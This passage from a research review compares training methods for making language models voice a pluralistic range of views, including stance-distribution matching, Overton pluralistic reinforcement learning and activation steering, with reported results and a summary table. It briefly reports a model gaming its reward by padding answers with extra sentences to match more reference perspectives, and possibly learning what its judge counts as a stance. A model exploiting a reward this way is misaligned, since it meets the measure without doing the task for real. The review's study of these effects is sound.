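Stance-distribution matching, the practical version, uses two language-model judges during training. One identifies which prompts concern the chosen dimension, and the other scores each answer on a seven-point stance scale. The model gets a higher reward for stances that have recently appeared less often than the target distribution specifies.

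Dierking and colleagues tested it twice, each time rewarding one side of one cultural dimension and setting a target for another. The targets partly worked. The divergence between the model's stances and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 on deference to authority, and from 1.12 to 0.67 on individual or group interests. The default on the two rewarded dimensions still moved toward the rewarded side, from 43% to 97% in one test and from 82% to 91% in the other.

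But the method pools stances over all relevant questions before comparing them with the target. A model could meet a 50–50 target by always favouring authority on half the questions and always opposing it on the other half. It would then be the fixed-view model, whose stance varies only between questions.

Dierking and colleagues recognize this possibility. They argue that a pooled target is more natural because, in use, perspectives should appear in the right proportions across prompts, and a model doesn't need to express a different view when someone repeats a request. This would be a reasonable aim for a model's overall leaning, but it doesn't address homogenization within a question, which matters because thousands of people ask about the same issue. Their results are also pooled, so they can't show whether within-question variation increased. A tester could find out by sampling several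 answers to each question before and after training, and splitting the variance into within-question and between-question parts each time.

#### Who chooses the target

The method can't determine what the target should be. A developer could match survey results, give each side equal weight, or give minority views more weight than their share of the population. Matching a survey raises the problems of distributional pluralism again, such as which population to match. Equal weight could give a fringe view half of all answers.

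The shape of the target is also a choice about values. Dierking and colleagues used two targets, both symmetrical and with no weight on the neutral midpoint. In the second test, neutral answers fell from 24% to 14%, which counted as progress. A developer who prefers Overton pluralism might count the drop as a loss if some of the lost neutral answers were fair accounts of both sides.

The same kind of judge scored the answers during and after training, so the model may have learned what that judge counts as a stance. Measuring again with human raters or a different judge would help rule this out.

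### Training for several views in one answer

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models to include more views in each answer. They mainly rewarded coverage, the share of reference perspectives that an answer included. They also rewarded perspectives that didn't duplicate each other, with a fifth of the weight, and gave a small reward for following a set format, in which the model listed the perspectives and then summarized them.

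A small embedding model matched the answer's perspectives with the references. At first, several sentences in an answer could match the same reference, so the researchers allowed each reference only one match. On questions with five reference perspectives, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had a coverage score of 54.6 with this rule and 39.4 without it.

The trained models improved greatly on held-out questions from the same dataset. The trained Qwen3-8B averaged 47.2, while the untrained version averaged 27.3 when told to give multiple perspectives. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39.2 with the same instruction.

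The reward for distinct perspectives kept the model from exploiting answer length. Without this reward, answers kept getting longer during training, because each extra sentence was another chance to match a reference. Adding it made answer length level off, while coverage stayed about the same.

The reference perspectives used to measure coverage come from ValuePrism, a dataset that a language model wrote and people reviewed. The researchers also used language models to remove duplicates and to add perspectives where a situation had fewer than five. A high coverage score therefore shows that an answer includes views people found acceptable, but not that it includes the views people would have expressed themselves.

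Fu, Son and Bogunovic also tested Qwen3-8B outside this dataset, on an adjusted version of OvertonBench. It scored 0.428 after training, 27% higher than the 0.337 it scored when untrained but told to cover several perspectives. The improvement on the original dataset was much larger, at 73%. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained Qwen3-8B, at 0.441. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced these scores, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues had checked predictions from Gemini 2.5 Pro against people's ratings. Because both the benchmark and the judge changed, the scores can't be compared with the 0.35–0.41 that earlier models received from people's ratings.

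Even if a model is successfully trained to present several perspectives, the variance of stances may not change, since every resident who asks about car-free streets could receive the same list of views. The tester should therefore measure the coverage of views within each answer. The tester should also ask some settled questions, because a model that has learned to present five perspectives on everything might offer five on whether vaccines cause autism.

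#### Steering a model's internal activity

A remedy can also improve one kind of pluralism more than another. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) selected about six values relevant to each question, such as tradition or fairness, and altered a model's internal activity to produce one comment for each value. A second model then used the comments to write an answer or estimate a distribution of opinion.

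They compared this steering method with one that writes comments from different personas, using Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters as the second model. On general questions, the two methods covered almost the same share of relevant values (30.3% and 30.0%) and followed a requested perspective about equally often (37.3% and 37.7%). But the steering method came much closer to human answer distributions, with a distance of 0.25 instead of 0.38. Nearly all the improvement was in distributional pluralism, which an average of the three scores would not have shown.

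### Remedies compared

| Remedy | What it should change | Evidence that it did | Side effect to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation in the prompt | Differences between personas, which users experience as repeat variation if the product assigns them at random | Yao found most of the gain from personas came from this one sentence | Stereotypes, and opinions nobody holds |
| Higher temperature | Repeat variation | Yao found almost no gain from 0.7 to 1.0 | Incoherent answers |
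| Follow-up questions or group discussion | Range of opinions within a conversation | Yao found more spread, and different opinions from each design | Personas that converge, and differences due to chance |
| Verbalized sampling | Repeat variation if a program draws one answer, or range within an answer if users see the list | Indirect: GPT-4o described public opinion better than its answers reproduced it | Missing minority views and made-up probabilities |
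| Recognition training | Steerability, with little change to the default | Dierking and colleagues raised steerability from 0.9% to 95% on cultural questions | Unusable answers, or a default that moves |
| Spectrum Tuning | Across-user variation | Needs a test on contested questions with several answers per user | Repeating users' views back to them |
| Stance-distribution matching | Repeat variation within a question | Dierking and colleagues moved pooled stances toward the target, which doesn't show a change within questions | One fixed side per question, and fewer balanced answers |
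| Overton reinforcement learning | Range within an answer | Fu, Son and Bogunovic raised coverage from 0.337 to 0.428 on an adjusted benchmark | False balance on settled questions, and padding |
| Steering internal activity | Range within an answer, steerability or the match with a population, depending on how the second model uses the comments | Zheng and colleagues found a clear gain over personas only in the match with a population | Caricatured values |
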